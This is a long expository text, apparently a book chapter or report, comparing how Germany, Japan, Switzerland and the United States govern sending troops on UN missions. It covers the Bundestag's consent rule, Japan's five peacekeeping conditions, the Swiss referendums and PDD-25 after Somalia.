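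The Federal Constitutional Court (2008) held that the government had violated the Bundestag's rights by failing to seek approval for the flights between 26 February and 17 April 2003. Approval is required, even if no shots are fired, when the facts give a concrete reason to expect that soldiers will become involved in fighting. The court examined those facts itself instead of deferring to the government, and it resolved doubtful cases in parliament's favour. This leaves the German government less discretion than American Presidents have claimed under the War Powers Resolution, where the executive's own view of "hostilities" has usually prevailed.

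In February 2011 German military aircraft carrying armed paratroopers flew 132 people out of Libya in an operation that ended within hours. The government called it humanitarian and never asked for the Bundestag's consent, so the Greens went to court. The Bundesverfassungsgericht's *Zur Reichweite des wehrverfassungsrechtlichen Parlamentsvorbehalts für den Einsatz bewaffneter Streitkräfte in Eilfällen* (2015) confirmed that the consent rule covers all armed missions abroad, including those outside any collective security system. But the Greens lost, because a government that acts in a genuine emergency need not seek approval for a mission that ended before the Bundestag could consider it, since a later vote could not recall the troops. The government still had to inform the members.

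### Could Germany promise troops in advance?

An agreement under Article 43 of the UN Charter would be very hard to reconcile with the consent rule, because the Bundestag must vote on each mission. The US Congress planned in 1945 to vote only on the agreement itself.

Nolte argued in 1994 that states would make agreements under Article 43 of the UN Charter so that they could take their national decisions early and the Security Council could act quickly. In 1947 the Council's permanent members had agreed that a state might reserve a right to recall its troops only for its own self-defence and, at most, for a closely defined national emergency. A right to recall them because parliament had voted no would go beyond those limits. Germany would not breach the Charter by insisting on such a right, since Article 43 obliges states only to negotiate, but the scheme would fail if several important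 states did the same. Germany's own emergency exception would not solve the problem, because it lets the government act only provisionally and the Bundestag can still undo the decision.

His solution relied on Article 24(1). He argued that an agreement giving the Council nearly irrevocable command over certain German units would be a transfer of sovereign powers, which the Bundestag could approve by ordinary statute, without amending the Basic Law. In that one vote, the Bundestag would give up its right to vote each time the Council later called on the units.

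The Court's Lisbon judgment of 30 June 2009 makes this route very doubtful. The judgment upheld the European Union's Lisbon Treaty but described the Bundestag's consent to deployments abroad as *integrationsfest*, meaning roughly that Germany cannot give it away through European integration. The EU may have joint headquarters and units, but the decision to send German soldiers on a particular mission must stay with the Bundestag. Germany's representative in the EU Council has a constitutional duty to vote against any proposal that would bypass that consent.

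The ruling concerned the EU, so it does not formally settle what Germany may promise the Security Council. But it would be odd if the Bundestag could give the Council, in which Germany has no permanent seat, a power that it may not give to a union with its own elected parliament. It is safer to assume that Germany could sign an Article 43 agreement only if the Bundestag kept its vote on each later deployment. Lawyers disagree about whether even a constitutional amendment could remove that vote.

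Suppose Germany had such an agreement for 5,000 soldiers, and the Council called for 2,000 of them. The government would ask the Bundestag for its consent. If the Bundestag refused, the soldiers would not be sent, and Germany might be in default towards the UN, depending on what the agreement reserved.

### Does the rule make Germany unreliable?

Nolte warned in 1994 that the consent requirement could limit Germany's ability to cooperate promptly, and that other states might use it as an argument against a German seat on the Security Council. He also gave the best reply, which is that a German government normally has a majority in the Bundestag and can usually get its votes.

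By early 2026 the Bundestag had apparently never refused a government's request to send troops abroad. For about a decade it renewed its consent to German participation in the UN force in Mali, where at times around 1,000 Germans served under a UN commander. The closest vote came in November 2001, on joining the American campaign after the attacks of 11 September. Chancellor Gerhard Schröder doubted that his own coalition would support the deployment, so he tied it to a vote of confidence, which he won by 336 to 326, two votes more than he needed.

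The Bundestag's unbroken run of approvals is weak evidence that the consent rule has little effect, because ministers do not submit requests they expect to lose and can make a mandate acceptable to their backbenchers with low troop ceilings and safe areas of operation. The rule may instead deter governments from proposing some missions. Allies notice this most in mixed units. Germans made up roughly a third of NATO's AWACS crews, but when the aircraft began flying over Afghanistan in January 2011, they flew without Germans because the government had not yet asked for a mandate. Two months later, the government withdrew German crews from AWACS flights over the Mediterranean to keep out of the war in Libya. That withdrawal was the cabinet's own policy and would have caused the same gap even if the Bundestag had no vote.

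In 2015 a commission under the former defence minister Volker Rühe proposed ways to ease the problem. One was to let soldiers serve in international headquarters without the Bundestag's consent, as long as they were outside the war zone and did not operate weapons, according to *Die Rechtsprechung des BVerfG z ParlBetG* (2015), a paper by the lawyers' peace group IALANA. The coalition introduced a bill the following year but did not pass it before the 2017 election, so the Act kept its original rules.

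Since then Germany has begun to station a brigade in Lithuania that is due to have about 5,000 people by the end of 2027. The government has not sought a mandate, because it does not expect soldiers on an ally's territory in peacetime to become involved in fighting. If Russia attacked, the Bundestag would have to consent to their use, even though it has already approved the NATO treaty. The emergency exception would let them start fighting immediately, before the Bundestag consented.

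No such exception applies to a planned mission. In January 2026, when European governments were discussing a force to secure a future ceasefire in Ukraine, Chancellor Friedrich Merz said that Germany might contribute from neighbouring NATO territory, but that the government and the Bundestag would decide once the conditions were clear. Until that vote, other governments could include German units in their plans only provisionally.

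## Japan and Switzerland since 1992: pacifism, neutrality and UN service

Germany's judges found permission for UN service in a constitutional clause that does not mention soldiers. Japan's lawyers had to justify UN service under a constitution that appears to forbid having soldiers at all. The Swiss constitution was less of an obstacle, but Swiss citizens can demand a referendum on any new federal law. On 12 June 1994, a month before the German judgment, they rejected a law that would have let the government lend a battalion to the UN.

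### Article 9 and the UN force that Japan could not join

In Article 9 of its 1947 constitution, Japan renounces war "as a sovereign right of the nation" and the threat or use of force to settle international disputes, and undertakes never to maintain land, sea or air forces. Japan has nonetheless had the Self-Defense Forces (SDF) since 1954. In December of that year, the government adopted the interpretation that justifies them, under which Japan may use force only to resist an armed attack on its own territory, and only the minimum needed.

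This exception does not cover a war fought for the Security Council, because the country being fought will not usually have attacked Japan. In a written answer in 1980, the government said that the constitution does not permit the SDF to join a UN force whose purpose and duties involve the use of force (quoted in 濵本 (2022), *国連の平和維持活動への日本の関与*, lecture notes from Kyoto University). That wording left open service in a UN force that does not fight. In 1961 the head of the Cabinet Legislation Bureau, which advises ministers on the constitution, had already told the Diet, Japan's parliament, that the obstacle to such service was the SDF's own statute, which did not provide for it.

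No government made use of this opening for thirty years. In June 1954 the upper house had passed a resolution against sending the SDF abroad, and ministers obeyed it although it had no legal force. This was awkward for a country that had made "UN-centrism" one of the three declared principles of its diplomacy (佐道 2015, *冷戦終結とPKOへの参加*). In 1958 Japan refused the Secretary-General's request to contribute to the observer mission in Lebanon. The Foreign Ministry drafted a bill in 1966 that mentioned SDF personnel for UN missions (Ishizuka 2023), but it was never enacted.

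Article 9 also had a bolder reading, under which Japan could fight for the UN. *国連の集団安全保障と日本*, a study of how official views changed between 1952 and 1990, notes that Prime Minister Toshiki Kaifu hinted at this reading after Iraq invaded Kuwait. It says he told reporters on 15 October 1990 that enforcement under Chapter VII of the Charter differed from collective self-defence, which the government held to be unconstitutional, and that the constitutional position of such enforcement needed study. The argument is that Japan renounced war as a sovereign right, and a state that fights on the Council's orders is not exercising a right of its own. American senators had reasoned similarly in 1945 when they called UN enforcement police work. But without an Article 43 agreement, Japan would have to choose to send its soldiers and would keep full command of them, so the force they used would still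 seem to be Japan's.

The government never adopted this reading. Its bill to support the coalition against Iraq failed that autumn because the ruling Liberal Democratic Party (LDP) had no majority in the upper house. Japan instead paid about $13 billion towards the war, and American politicians accused it of chequebook diplomacy. Germany, which had also sent no troops to fight, sent minesweepers as soon as the war ended. Japan followed with its own in April 1991, and ministers began work on a narrower law for UN peacekeeping.

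### The five conditions

The LDP still needed votes in the upper house, and two moderate opposition parties set conditions for their support. Komeito, a party with Buddhist roots, asked for strict conditions on every deployment and a freeze on infantry work. The Democratic Socialists wanted the Diet to vote before the freeze could be lifted. The Socialists opposed the bill and tried to delay it by walking as slowly as possible to the ballot box, but the Diet passed the International Peace Cooperation Act in June 1992.

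The five conditions were:

1. The parties to the conflict have agreed to a ceasefire.
2. The parties and the host state consent to the UN operation and to Japan's part in it.
3. The operation is impartial between the parties.
4. If any of these conditions ceases to hold, Japan may suspend its work or withdraw.
5. Japanese soldiers use weapons only as far as they must to protect lives.

Japan's *Act on Cooperation with United Nations Peacekeeping Operations and Other Operations* (1992; Japanese Law Translation, amended to 2024) also permits operations where the fighting is over and no parties to the conflict remain, or where no fighting has begun. In those cases the host state's consent matters most and the ceasefire condition does not apply. No more than 2,000 people in total may do such work, the same limit that Finland set.

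The fifth condition rests on a distinction between the "use of weapons" and the "use of force". Article 2 of the Act requires that Japan's cooperation "must not fall under the threat by force or use of force". Soldiers in a dangerous country still need guns, so the government argued in 1991 that every human being has a natural right to protect his own life, and that a soldier who fires for that reason is not using force in the sense of Article 9. Taken literally, this leaves the decision to fire to the individual. The original Act did require each soldier to judge for himself, until the Diet gave the decision to the superior officer on the spot in 1998. Soldiers may still injure someone only where the ordinary criminal law of self-defence or necessity would excuse it.

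Japan's rule on self-defence was narrower than the UN's, which extends to defending the mission. A Japanese engineer could defend himself and the colleagues beside him, but he had no authority to help if gunmen attacked a Dutch unit a kilometre away.

The freeze covered the core duties of a peacekeeping infantry battalion, such as monitoring a ceasefire, patrolling a buffer zone and checking vehicles for weapons. Japanese units could mend roads, carry supplies and treat the sick. The Diet lifted the freeze in 2001, and its own power of approval then came into effect. The 2015 security laws added two more duties, so the Act now sorts the work roughly like this:

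| Work of an SDF unit | Approval needed | When soldiers may use weapons |
|---|---|---|
| Engineering, transport, medical care | Cabinet | To protect themselves, colleagues and people in their care, or a camp they share with foreign troops |
| Ceasefire monitoring, buffer zones, weapons checks | Cabinet and Diet | The same |
| Protecting residents, guarding an area, manning checkpoints | Cabinet and Diet | Also to protect others and to stop people obstructing the work |
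| Rescuing UN staff or aid workers in sudden danger | Cabinet | Also to protect the people they are rescuing |

Where the Act requires the Diet's approval, each house should try to decide within seven days, and the Prime Minister must ask again if the work is to last more than two years. If the Diet is not sitting, he may send the troops first, but he must end the work promptly if the Diet then refuses. The written rule is close to the German one, but it has mattered very little because Japan has never sent an infantry unit to a UN operation. For engineers, the government only has to report its plan to the Diet. Rescue work, the last row of the table, also needs no vote, although it may well be the most likely of the four to end in a gunfight.

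### Command and instructions

The Act's drafters also had to deal with UN command. In October 1990 the government had defined joining a UN force as coming under its commander and acting as a member of the force. Japan's fourth condition requires that the government remain free to stop work, which it could not do if its soldiers had to obey every UN order.

The Act's drafters solved the problem of UN command by distinguishing between two Japanese terms. *Shiki*, or command, is the authority to direct soldiers and punish those who disobey, and Tokyo keeps it. The UN gives *sashizu*, or instructions. The Act's official English translation renders *sashizu* as "orders", so an English reader would not notice the distinction.

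If a UN force commander wants Japanese engineers to repair a bridge, the legal order must come from the Japanese government. The cabinet's plan for the deployment fixes the country, the period, the size of the unit and the kinds of work. Under that plan, the Prime Minister, as head of the peace cooperation headquarters, issues guidelines on where, when and how the unit works. Article 8 requires him to make the guidelines conform to the instructions of the Secretary-General or his representative in the country. The Defence Minister then has the unit follow the guidelines, so the UN's instruction reaches the engineers as a Japanese order. The Prime Minister may delegate changes in the guidelines to someone in the field, so that not every task has to be referred to Tokyo.

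If the plan does not include a kind of work, the cabinet has to amend the plan first. This happened in Cambodia, where the UN wanted the engineers to supply water, fuel and medical care as well as repair roads.

Under an exception in Article 8 of the Act, the Prime Minister need not follow the UN's instructions on suspending work when the ceasefire, consent or impartiality no longer holds. This exception is narrower than Japanese politicians sometimes imply. The guidelines must also cover pausing work to avoid danger, and on the Act's wording those passages must conform to the UN's instructions. The cabinet can still end the deployment altogether.

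Most of what Japan calls *sashizu* is the operational control that the UN gets from any troop-contributing state, although foreign officers found the Japanese arrangement baffling. The difference is that the Japanese Act requires the government to provide in advance for its unit to stop work on grounds that Tokyo judges for itself, despite the UN's ban on national instructions. A commander with a Japanese unit therefore has to plan for losing its services when the ceasefire fails, which is probably when he needs them most.

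The 2015 laws added an exception that lets the Defence Minister send an individual officer, with that officer's consent, to help manage a whole UN force. A Japanese general could therefore direct foreign infantry in fighting that Japanese units would have to avoid.

### From Cambodia to South Sudan

The first unit under the Act, a contingent of engineers, went to Cambodia in September 1992 (International Peace Institute, profile of Japan, 2020). The conditions were tested almost at once. The Khmer Rouge had signed the peace agreement but refused to disarm, then boycotted the UN-organised election. In April and May 1993 attackers killed a Japanese UN volunteer and a Japanese police officer. Some politicians wanted to bring all the Japanese personnel home, but the government replied that the ceasefire still held as a whole and kept them in Cambodia.

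Japanese election monitors were also working in the countryside, and the engineers had no legal authority to guard them. The army sent teams on routes that passed the polling stations, officially to "gather information" on roads and bridges. If gunmen had attacked the monitors, the soldiers would apparently have had to put themselves in the line of fire before they could lawfully shoot back.

For two decades, Japanese troops on UN service remained barred from going to the aid of people elsewhere, though the official reason changed. According to the statements listed by 濵本, the government told the upper house in October 2007 that the existing law did not allow it, and said in committee in May 2014 that the constitution did not. In September 2015 the Diet allowed it by ordinary statute, in the same package of laws that let Japan fight in defence of an ally under certain conditions.

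The government now argued that if the host state and any parties to the conflict firmly consent to the UN's presence, no attacker could be a state or state-like organization. Shooting at attackers would then be closer to policing than to war, and Article 9 would not apply. The Act accordingly permits rescue and security work only where the government expects the consent to last for the whole deployment. This argument assumes that a government that has agreed to a UN mission controls its own army. It also leaves Japanese ministers to decide whether attackers are state-like.

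South Sudan tested both assumptions. Japan's cabinet created the corps for the mission there by an order of 18 November 2011, which it had amended six times by August 2015 (Cabinet Office, *南スーダン国際平和協力隊の設置等に関する政令*, 2011). At the end of 2012, 271 of the 278 Japanese in UN operations were in South Sudan, according to the International Peace Institute. Civil war broke out there a year later. Japan maintained that there was no armed conflict within the meaning of the Act, because the rebels did not hold territory in the organised way a state does.

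In July 2016, days of fighting in Juba, the capital, killed several hundred people, and some of it took place near the Japanese camp. That November the cabinet gave the next contingent the new rescue duty, without needing a vote in the Diet. The unit's daily reports from July, which the Defence Ministry had claimed no longer existed, were then found to describe "combat". Tomomi Inada, the Defence Minister, told the Diet in February 2017 that she avoided that word because it would raise a problem under Article 9. In March the government announced that the engineers would leave, saying their work had reached a natural end. It did not concede that any of the five conditions had failed. The last engineers left in May, and Inada resigned in July over the reports.

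Her answer shows the main weakness of the five conditions, which is that the government applying them also wants the mission to continue. Japanese courts have mostly avoided such questions, whereas Germany's Constitutional Court examined the facts itself when the Bundestag's rights were in dispute. The nearest exception came in 2008, when the Nagoya High Court found that Japanese flights carrying coalition troops into Baghdad had violated Article 9. The court still dismissed the claim, and the flights were not flown for the UN.

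Japan has sent no unit to a UN force since 2017. In 2026 it contributes mostly money, paying just under 7 per cent of the peacekeeping budget, the third-largest share after those of the United States and China. Its uniformed contribution is limited to a handful of staff officers at the South Sudan mission's headquarters and a few with the non-UN observer force in the Sinai.

### The Swiss vote of 12 June 1994

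Switzerland was not a member of the UN in 1992, because its voters had rejected membership by three to one in 1986. A speaker in a parliamentary debate noted that Swiss military observers were already serving in Yugoslavia and the Middle East (entscheidsuche.ch, 1993). These were individual officers, but the government wanted to offer a battalion.

The Swiss government sent parliament a bill in August 1992, two months after the Japanese Act passed. As Menzi (2010) summarises it in *Keine Blauhelme für die UNO*, the bill would let the government make troops available to the UN or to the Conference on Security and Co-operation in Europe (CSCE, the later OSCE) if every party directly involved in the conflict agreed. The troops would be impartial volunteers who used their weapons only in self-defence, and the government could recall them. Apart from the insistence on volunteers, these terms were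 nearly the same as Japan's, because both countries had copied the traditional UN model of a lightly armed force standing between sides that had stopped fighting.

The lower house approved the law by 127 votes to 23 and the upper house unanimously. The Lega dei Ticinesi, a small right-wing party from the Italian-speaking south, then collected signatures for a referendum, with help from other parties on the right.

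Its supporters argued that blue helmets were a first step into the UN, which voters had refused to join, and that sending them was incompatible with neutrality. The government had the better case on the narrow legal point, because the law of neutrality forbids a state to help one side in a war between states, and a force invited by every party helps neither side. The government presented the battalion as a modern version of Switzerland's tradition of good offices (mediation and similar services to countries in conflict), and promised to decide on each mission separately and negotiate its terms with the UN. But many voters understood neutrality as staying out of other people's conflicts altogether, so the legal argument did not address their objection. The opponents also had more money, some of it from Karl Schweri, who owned the Denner supermarkets.

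The law failed by 57.2 per cent to 42.8. The Swiss government's notice of the results (Bundesrat 1994) recorded 1,203,736 votes against and 899,626 in favour. Menzi puts turnout at 46.8 per cent, while the survey *Analyse der eidgenössischen Abstimmungen vom 12. Juni 1994* (Wernli, Sciarini and Barranco 1994), published that September, puts it a point lower. Only the French-speaking cantons of Vaud, Neuchâtel, Geneva and Jura voted yes.

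Of the three proposals that failed that day, the battalion was the only one that most Swiss voters opposed, so its defeat did not simply reflect a mood of saying no to everything. Most voters backed the other two, on promoting culture and on easier citizenship for young foreigners, but as constitutional amendments these also needed a majority of the cantons, which they did not get.

### The second vote, in 2001

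Switzerland continued to send unarmed personnel. From 1999 it had a company in the NATO-led force in Kosovo, and the company depended largely on Austrian soldiers for protection. The government proposed to revise the Military Act so that soldiers abroad could carry weapons, and a second bill would let the government sign agreements on training with foreign armies.

This time the opposition came from both left and right. The Campaign for an Independent and Neutral Switzerland, a conservative group, fought the two bills as interference in foreign conflicts and the first step towards NATO. Pacifists on the left opposed only arming the troops and wanted the country to work on the causes of conflict. Samuel Schmid, the minister responsible, received death threats during the campaign. On 10 June 2001 voters approved armed service with 51.0 per cent of the vote and the training agreements with 51.1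 per cent (Menzi 2010, *Ein knappes Ja zu bewaffneten Friedenseinsätzen im Ausland*).

Support had risen by about eight points in seven years, but the question had changed too. In 1994 the government was asking to send a battalion that did not yet exist. In 2001 Swiss soldiers were already in Kosovo and could not protect themselves. In the survey after the vote, yes voters most often gave the safety of those soldiers as their reason. The result is therefore poor evidence that the Swiss had come to support UN service in general, although they voted to join the UN the following March.

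Under the revised Act, a mission needs a mandate from the UN or the OSCE and must fit the principles of Swiss foreign policy. Everyone who goes must be a trained volunteer. The government decides case by case which weapons they carry, and must consult the relevant committees of both houses before an armed mission. The full parliament must approve any armed mission that involves more than 100 soldiers or lasts more than three weeks, though in an emergency it can do so afterwards. Soldiers may not take part in combat to enforce peace.

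### A new reading or a new vote

The Japanese government loosened its limit in 2014 and 2015 without amending the constitution. It announced that the constitution permitted something it had recently called forbidden, and it needed only a cabinet decision and a majority in the Diet. Amending Article 9 would have required two-thirds of both houses and a referendum, and no part of the constitution has ever been amended. The Swiss ban on combat looks less firm because it is in an ordinary statute, but a Swiss government that wanted to loosen it would have to change the Act, and 50,000 citizens could then force a vote that the government might lose.

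Referendums have drawbacks too. Swiss voters could only answer yes or no, after a campaign in which one side had most of the money, and a shift of about one voter in a hundred would have reversed the 2001 result. Japan's method produced a more detailed law and let the government adjust it as peacekeeping changed. But because Japanese voters had never approved sending soldiers into a war zone, ministers had a strong reason to insist that South Sudan was not one.

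Neither state could now sign an Article 43 agreement for the kind of fighting that Article 42 describes. Japan's government reads its constitution as forbidding this, and Switzerland would first have to repeal its combat ban. Both could lawfully send 500 infantry to patrol a ceasefire line if all parties consented. The Swiss government would need 500 volunteers and a vote in parliament. The Japanese government would need the Diet's approval for its first infantry deployment under the Act, and would have to tell the UN that its battalion would follow UN instructions only until Tokyo decided that the ceasefire was over.

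## Somalia and Presidential Decision Directive 25, 1993–1994

The United States lent the UN a few thousand soldiers in Somalia for less than a year. On 3 and 4 October 1993, 18 Americans died in a raid in Mogadishu, the capital, and many members of Congress blamed the UN. But American officers commanded the raid, and the UN force commander had no authority over the unit that carried it out.

### Who commanded the Americans in Mogadishu

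American troops landed in Somalia in December 1992 under a Security Council resolution that let states use force to protect famine relief. An American general led the coalition, so the question of UN command did not arise. On 4 May 1993 he handed over to UNOSOM II, a force that the UN directed itself. Lieutenant General Cevik Bir of Turkey commanded the new force, and the US government had pressed the UN to choose a Turk.

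President Clinton divided the American troops who stayed behind between UN and US command. The Joint Chiefs of Staff record in their official history of the operation that, under a directive of 19 May, up to 4,000 support troops came under UN operational control and worked for Bir. A quick reaction force for emergencies stayed under US Central Command, the American headquarters in Florida responsible for the region. In August Washington added Task Force Ranger, a special operations unit under Major General William Garrison. It worked closely with the peacekeepers but was formally outside the UN chain of command, according to Defense Media Network's *Task Force Ranger 20th Anniversary*.

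| American unit | Approximate strength on 3 October 1993 | Who directed it |
|---|---|---|
| Supply, transport and other support troops | 2,600 | Bir, who had UN operational control |
| Quick reaction force | 1,450 | US Central Command; an American general had tactical control when it went into the field |
| Task Force Ranger | 450 | Garrison, who answered to US Central Command |

Major General Thomas Montgomery had tactical control of the quick reaction force. He was both Bir's deputy in the UN force and the commander of US forces in Somalia. If Bir wanted American infantry to rescue a besieged Pakistani post, he had to go through Montgomery, who could send them in the kinds of emergency that Washington and the UN had agreed on, though Clinton's directive allowed a UN sector commander to give the force tactical direction in some circumstances. Bir could give tasks to American supply units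 directly.

Clinton took a new but small step when he placed American troops under UN control in Somalia, since they were mostly there to supply other countries' soldiers. The Washington Post reported that summer that he was the first President to do so since the Korean War, but the comparison was misleading because an American general had commanded in Korea on the President's orders.

### An American raid on a UN mandate

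The UN did play a part in the events that led to the raid. On 5 June militiamen loyal to Mohammed Farah Aideed, a faction leader, killed 24 Pakistani peacekeepers. The next day the Security Council authorised the arrest of those responsible. Jonathan Howe, an American admiral who headed the UN mission, offered a $25,000 reward for information leading to Aideed's capture and telephoned Washington almost daily to ask for special forces.

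But American officials had helped write that mandate. Joint Staff officers at the Pentagon worked on the resolution over a single weekend, and American agencies had already drafted the broader resolution that set UNOSOM II's tasks. American officials also decided for themselves whether to send the special forces. General Colin Powell, chairman of the Joint Chiefs, and General Joseph Hoar of Central Command opposed sending them, and Hoar put the chance of catching Aideed at one in four. Both generals gave way in August, after one mine killed four American soldiers and another wounded four more.

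By late September, the administration was telling reporters that it now wanted to isolate Aideed rather than capture him. Nobody sent new orders to the commanders in Somalia, who kept hunting him and his lieutenants. On the afternoon of 3 October, Garrison's men seized 24 of Aideed's followers at a building near the Olympic Hotel. Militiamen then shot down two helicopters and trapped about 90 Americans around one of the wrecks.

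The rescue depended on the UN force. Montgomery borrowed four working tanks from the Pakistanis and 28 armoured carriers from the Malaysians, and American soldiers rode through the city in the Malaysian vehicles. Two Malaysians died. The column reached the crash sites at about 2.30 a.m., and the last of the trapped men were safe by seven. The Americans had 18 dead and 84 wounded, while the Somalis claimed 312 dead.

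Montgomery had asked for American tanks and armoured vehicles on 14 September. Les Aspin, the Secretary of Defense, refused, partly because he expected critics in Congress to object. Hoar and Montgomery later told senators that the armour would probably not have reduced the Rangers' casualties, but might have prevented losses in the relief force.

UN command in Somalia worked badly because Bir had too little control over the troops lent to him, which was nearly the opposite of what worried Congress. Italian units negotiated with Somali militias without telling him and refused direct orders to attack them, and small contingents from Kuwait and Saudi Arabia also rejected his commands. His headquarters had 22 per cent of its authorised staff when the UN took over in May. Washington added to the confusion by keeping the most powerful units in the city under its own command. On 12 July the quick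 reaction force attacked one of Aideed's command centres and killed elders of his clan. Many of the other contributing states had not been consulted, and Somali opinion turned sharply against the whole UN force.

### The Byrd amendment

Congress was already impatient before the raid. On 29 September the Senate had passed a non-binding resolution asking Clinton to obtain congressional authorisation by 15 November if he wanted to keep the troops in Somalia. After the raid, some members wanted all American troops withdrawn immediately. On 7 October Clinton announced that he would send 1,700 more soldiers, under American command, and withdraw nearly all American forces by 31 March 1994.

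Senator Robert Byrd of West Virginia, who chaired the Appropriations Committee, turned that promise into law. Congress adopted his amendment as section 8151 of *Public Law 103-139* (1993), the defence appropriations act for 1994. It cut off money for military operations in Somalia after 31 March 1994 unless the President asked for more time and Congress agreed, though a few troops could stay to protect American diplomats and citizens. It also required American combat forces in Somalia to be under the command and control of American commanders. In the Congressional Record (1994), a senator who had opposed leaving by Christmas recalled the March date as a compromise and regretted that the world had seen the United States "not sticking with its commitment".

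In the House, Representative Benjamin Gilman of New York introduced a resolution under the War Powers Resolution directing Clinton to remove the troops by 31 January. Such a resolution does not go to the President for signature, and since a 1983 Supreme Court ruling most lawyers have doubted that Congress can bind him that way. Byrd's amendment avoided this problem because it was part of an act that Clinton signed. It also used Congress's power over spending, which even strong believers in presidential authority accept.

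The command condition was the less secure part. When Clinton signed the act on 11 November, he wrote in *Statement on Signing the Department of Defense Appropriations Act, 1994* (Clinton, 1993) that he did not read the condition as restricting his powers as Commander in Chief. He said these powers included placing American combat troops under a foreign officer's "temporary tactical control" where their safety required it, but he accepted that the troops would remain under American operational command at all times.

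This reservation was narrow, and a President might want it for situations like the night of 3 October, when American infantry went into battle in another army's vehicles and somebody had to direct the column. But a signing statement records how a President intends to apply a law and cannot change what the law requires. Nobody tested Clinton's reading in court, and the last large group of Marines left Mogadishu on 25 March, six days before the funding ended.

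The funding condition changed little in practice. American officers already controlled the quick reaction force and Task Force Ranger, and Bir could keep command of the support troops because the condition covered only combat forces. Still, attaching a command rule to the money for a particular operation was a new kind of limit, since Congress had left command out of the UN Participation Act in 1945.

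### A year of drafting

The administration had begun reviewing its peacekeeping policy early in 1993, before Bir took over in Mogadishu. The Washington Post obtained drafts of the review and reported on them. Senator Don Nickles of Oklahoma had the reports printed in the Congressional Record on 18 October. *PRD-13 Peacekeeping Operations*, a Federation of American Scientists page named after the order that started the review, reproduces them.

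In June the Post described plans for a much wider American role. The Joint Chiefs had dropped their traditional insistence on American command and would consider each case separately. By August the plans were more cautious. A draft that senior officials had approved in July still accepted UN operational control, but rejected the standing rapid deployment force that Clinton had endorsed as a candidate. Officials would not set aside any American units for the UN, or even promise types of help in advance. American commanders would keep a separate reporting line to their own superiors and would disobey UN orders that they judged illegal, outside the mandate or "militarily imprudent and unsound".

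The Post expected Clinton to sign that month, but he signed Presidential Decision Directive 25 on 3 May 1994, after nine more months of argument. The main safeguards on command were already in the July draft, nearly three months before the Mogadishu raid, although PDD-25 is commonly treated as a reaction to the raid. The Federation of American Scientists attributes the rewriting to opposition from Congress and the public. That opposition seems to explain the delay and probably the more cautious tone. It is hard to establish how much of the final wording came from the raid because most of the records are closed for national security reasons, according to the Clinton Library's guide to the files.

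One change after July made the policy easier for the UN to accept. The July draft had told American commanders to disobey an order they thought imprudent. Pentagon officials had admitted that other countries' troops could use the same rule against them. "Do we want the Turks to say, 'I don't like that order?'" one officer asked the Post. Under the final version, American commanders refer illegal orders and orders outside the mandate to their American superiors, but only after trying to settle the matter with the UN commander.

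### Lending control and keeping command

In 1994 the public saw only a summary of the directive, the State Department's *Clinton Administration Policy on Reforming Multilateral Peace Operations* (1994). The White House's *Presidential Decision Directive/NSC-25* (1994) has since been declassified. It consists of a short memorandum from Clinton, a longer policy guidance document and nine annexes.

Clinton wrote, "As President, I retain and will not relinquish command authority over U.S. forces." By command authority he meant full command, but he would consider, case by case, placing suitable units under the operational control of "a competent UN commander" in an operation that the Council had authorised. He would weigh the American interests at stake, the size of the force, the danger, the likely duration, the rules of engagement and whether it was an enforcement mission.

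The larger the American military role, the less likely the President would be to accept a UN commander over the whole American force. If many Americans were likely to fight, they should "ordinarily" serve under American command or through NATO, another capable regional body or a coalition. The policy therefore made UN control most acceptable for small deployments, where it mattered least. A foreign general might command a few hundred American engineers, but almost certainly not an infantry division.

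Clinton kept safeguards for any unit he lent to the UN. Its officers could report separately to American superiors, and American officers would handle discipline and evaluation. Clinton could end the unit's participation at any time and take whatever action he thought necessary to protect it.

If the President lent an American battalion to a UN force monitoring a ceasefire, its colonel would obey the force commander's order to guard a road. An order to pursue a militia across the border would fall outside the mandate, so the colonel would object to the force commander and, if that failed, refer the order to his American superiors. An order to hold a dangerously exposed hill would be a harder case because it would be legal and within the mandate. The directive would give the colonel no ground to refer it, even if he thought it foolish. He could still report his doubts through the American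 chain of command, and the President could then withdraw the battalion.

The case of the exposed hill shows how much depended on the separate reporting line. PDD-25 has no equivalent of the UN's later ban on acting on instructions from home, and such a ban would be hard to reconcile with the President's right to take "whatever actions" he thinks necessary to protect endangered troops. In the public summary, State Department officials denied any intention to subvert the UN chain of command. They expected questions of legality, mandate and "prudence" to be settled on the ground before anyone issued the order. Evidently they still considered prudence relevant, although it was no longer on the list of grounds for referral.

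The summary is more precise than the directive on what operational control excludes. Its list is close to the one the Congressional Research Service later gave, but it adds that a UN commander could not change the mission.

### What the public summary left out

The full text makes two legal points that the summary omits. First, the White House decided not to seek any agreement under Article 43 for the time being, calling its own proposals a workable and preferable alternative. Under those proposals, Washington would tell the UN what forces it might be able to offer, so that planners could keep a database, but listing a unit would not commit the President to send it.

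The State Department disclosed in its summary that the United States would not set aside particular units or support a standing UN army. Readers could infer from this that Clinton would not negotiate an agreement to supply forces to the Security Council, but not what the legal consequence would be. Under section 6 of the UN Participation Act, the President can supply forces without a further vote in Congress only if they are covered by such an agreement and Congress has approved it. By declining to negotiate one, Clinton left unused the only procedure Congress had enacted for supplying combat troops to the Council.

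The second omission was a plan to ask Congress, at "some future appropriate time", to loosen section 7 of the Act, which lets the President lend the UN up to 1,000 non-combatants. The administration would first seek to lift the limits on personnel for peacekeeping by consent. Then, "to the extent that it is politically feasible", it would try to remove the bar on using the section for enforcement operations and combat.

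The plan suggests that officials knew how little section 7 allowed. They had recently lent the UN well over 1,000 support troops for an enforcement mission in Somalia. Section 7 does not cover such missions, so they needed some other authority, presumably the President's constitutional powers. Fisher, who reads the Act as the only lawful route for lending troops, could fairly cite the plan as support. But the plan does not amount to an admission, because a government may ask for a clearer statute while believing it can act without one, and Clinton's whole policy on operational control was based on that belief. Congress never made the change.

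The White House was more open about the War Powers Resolution. In both versions of the directive, it backed a proposal by four senators to replace the 60-day limit on unauthorised hostilities with a system of consultation. The directive also promised monthly briefings for congressional staff and an annual report on peace operations, but it did not promise members a vote.

### An order to the executive branch

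A presidential directive is an instruction from the President to the people who work for him. Clinton addressed PDD-25 to the Vice President, the Secretaries of State and Defense, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs and a few other officials. An official who ignored it could lose his job.

The directive has little legal force beyond that. It cannot override a statute, and Clinton acknowledged that any transfer of operational control had to comply with the Constitution, federal law and military law. It also gives no one outside the executive a right to sue. If a President had lent a battalion without considering how long the mission would last, no soldier or member of Congress could have asked a judge to recall it on that ground. Such a case would have failed anyway, because the wording leaves the President free to decide otherwise. He "will consider" certain factors, and large combat forces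 should "ordinarily" stay under American control.

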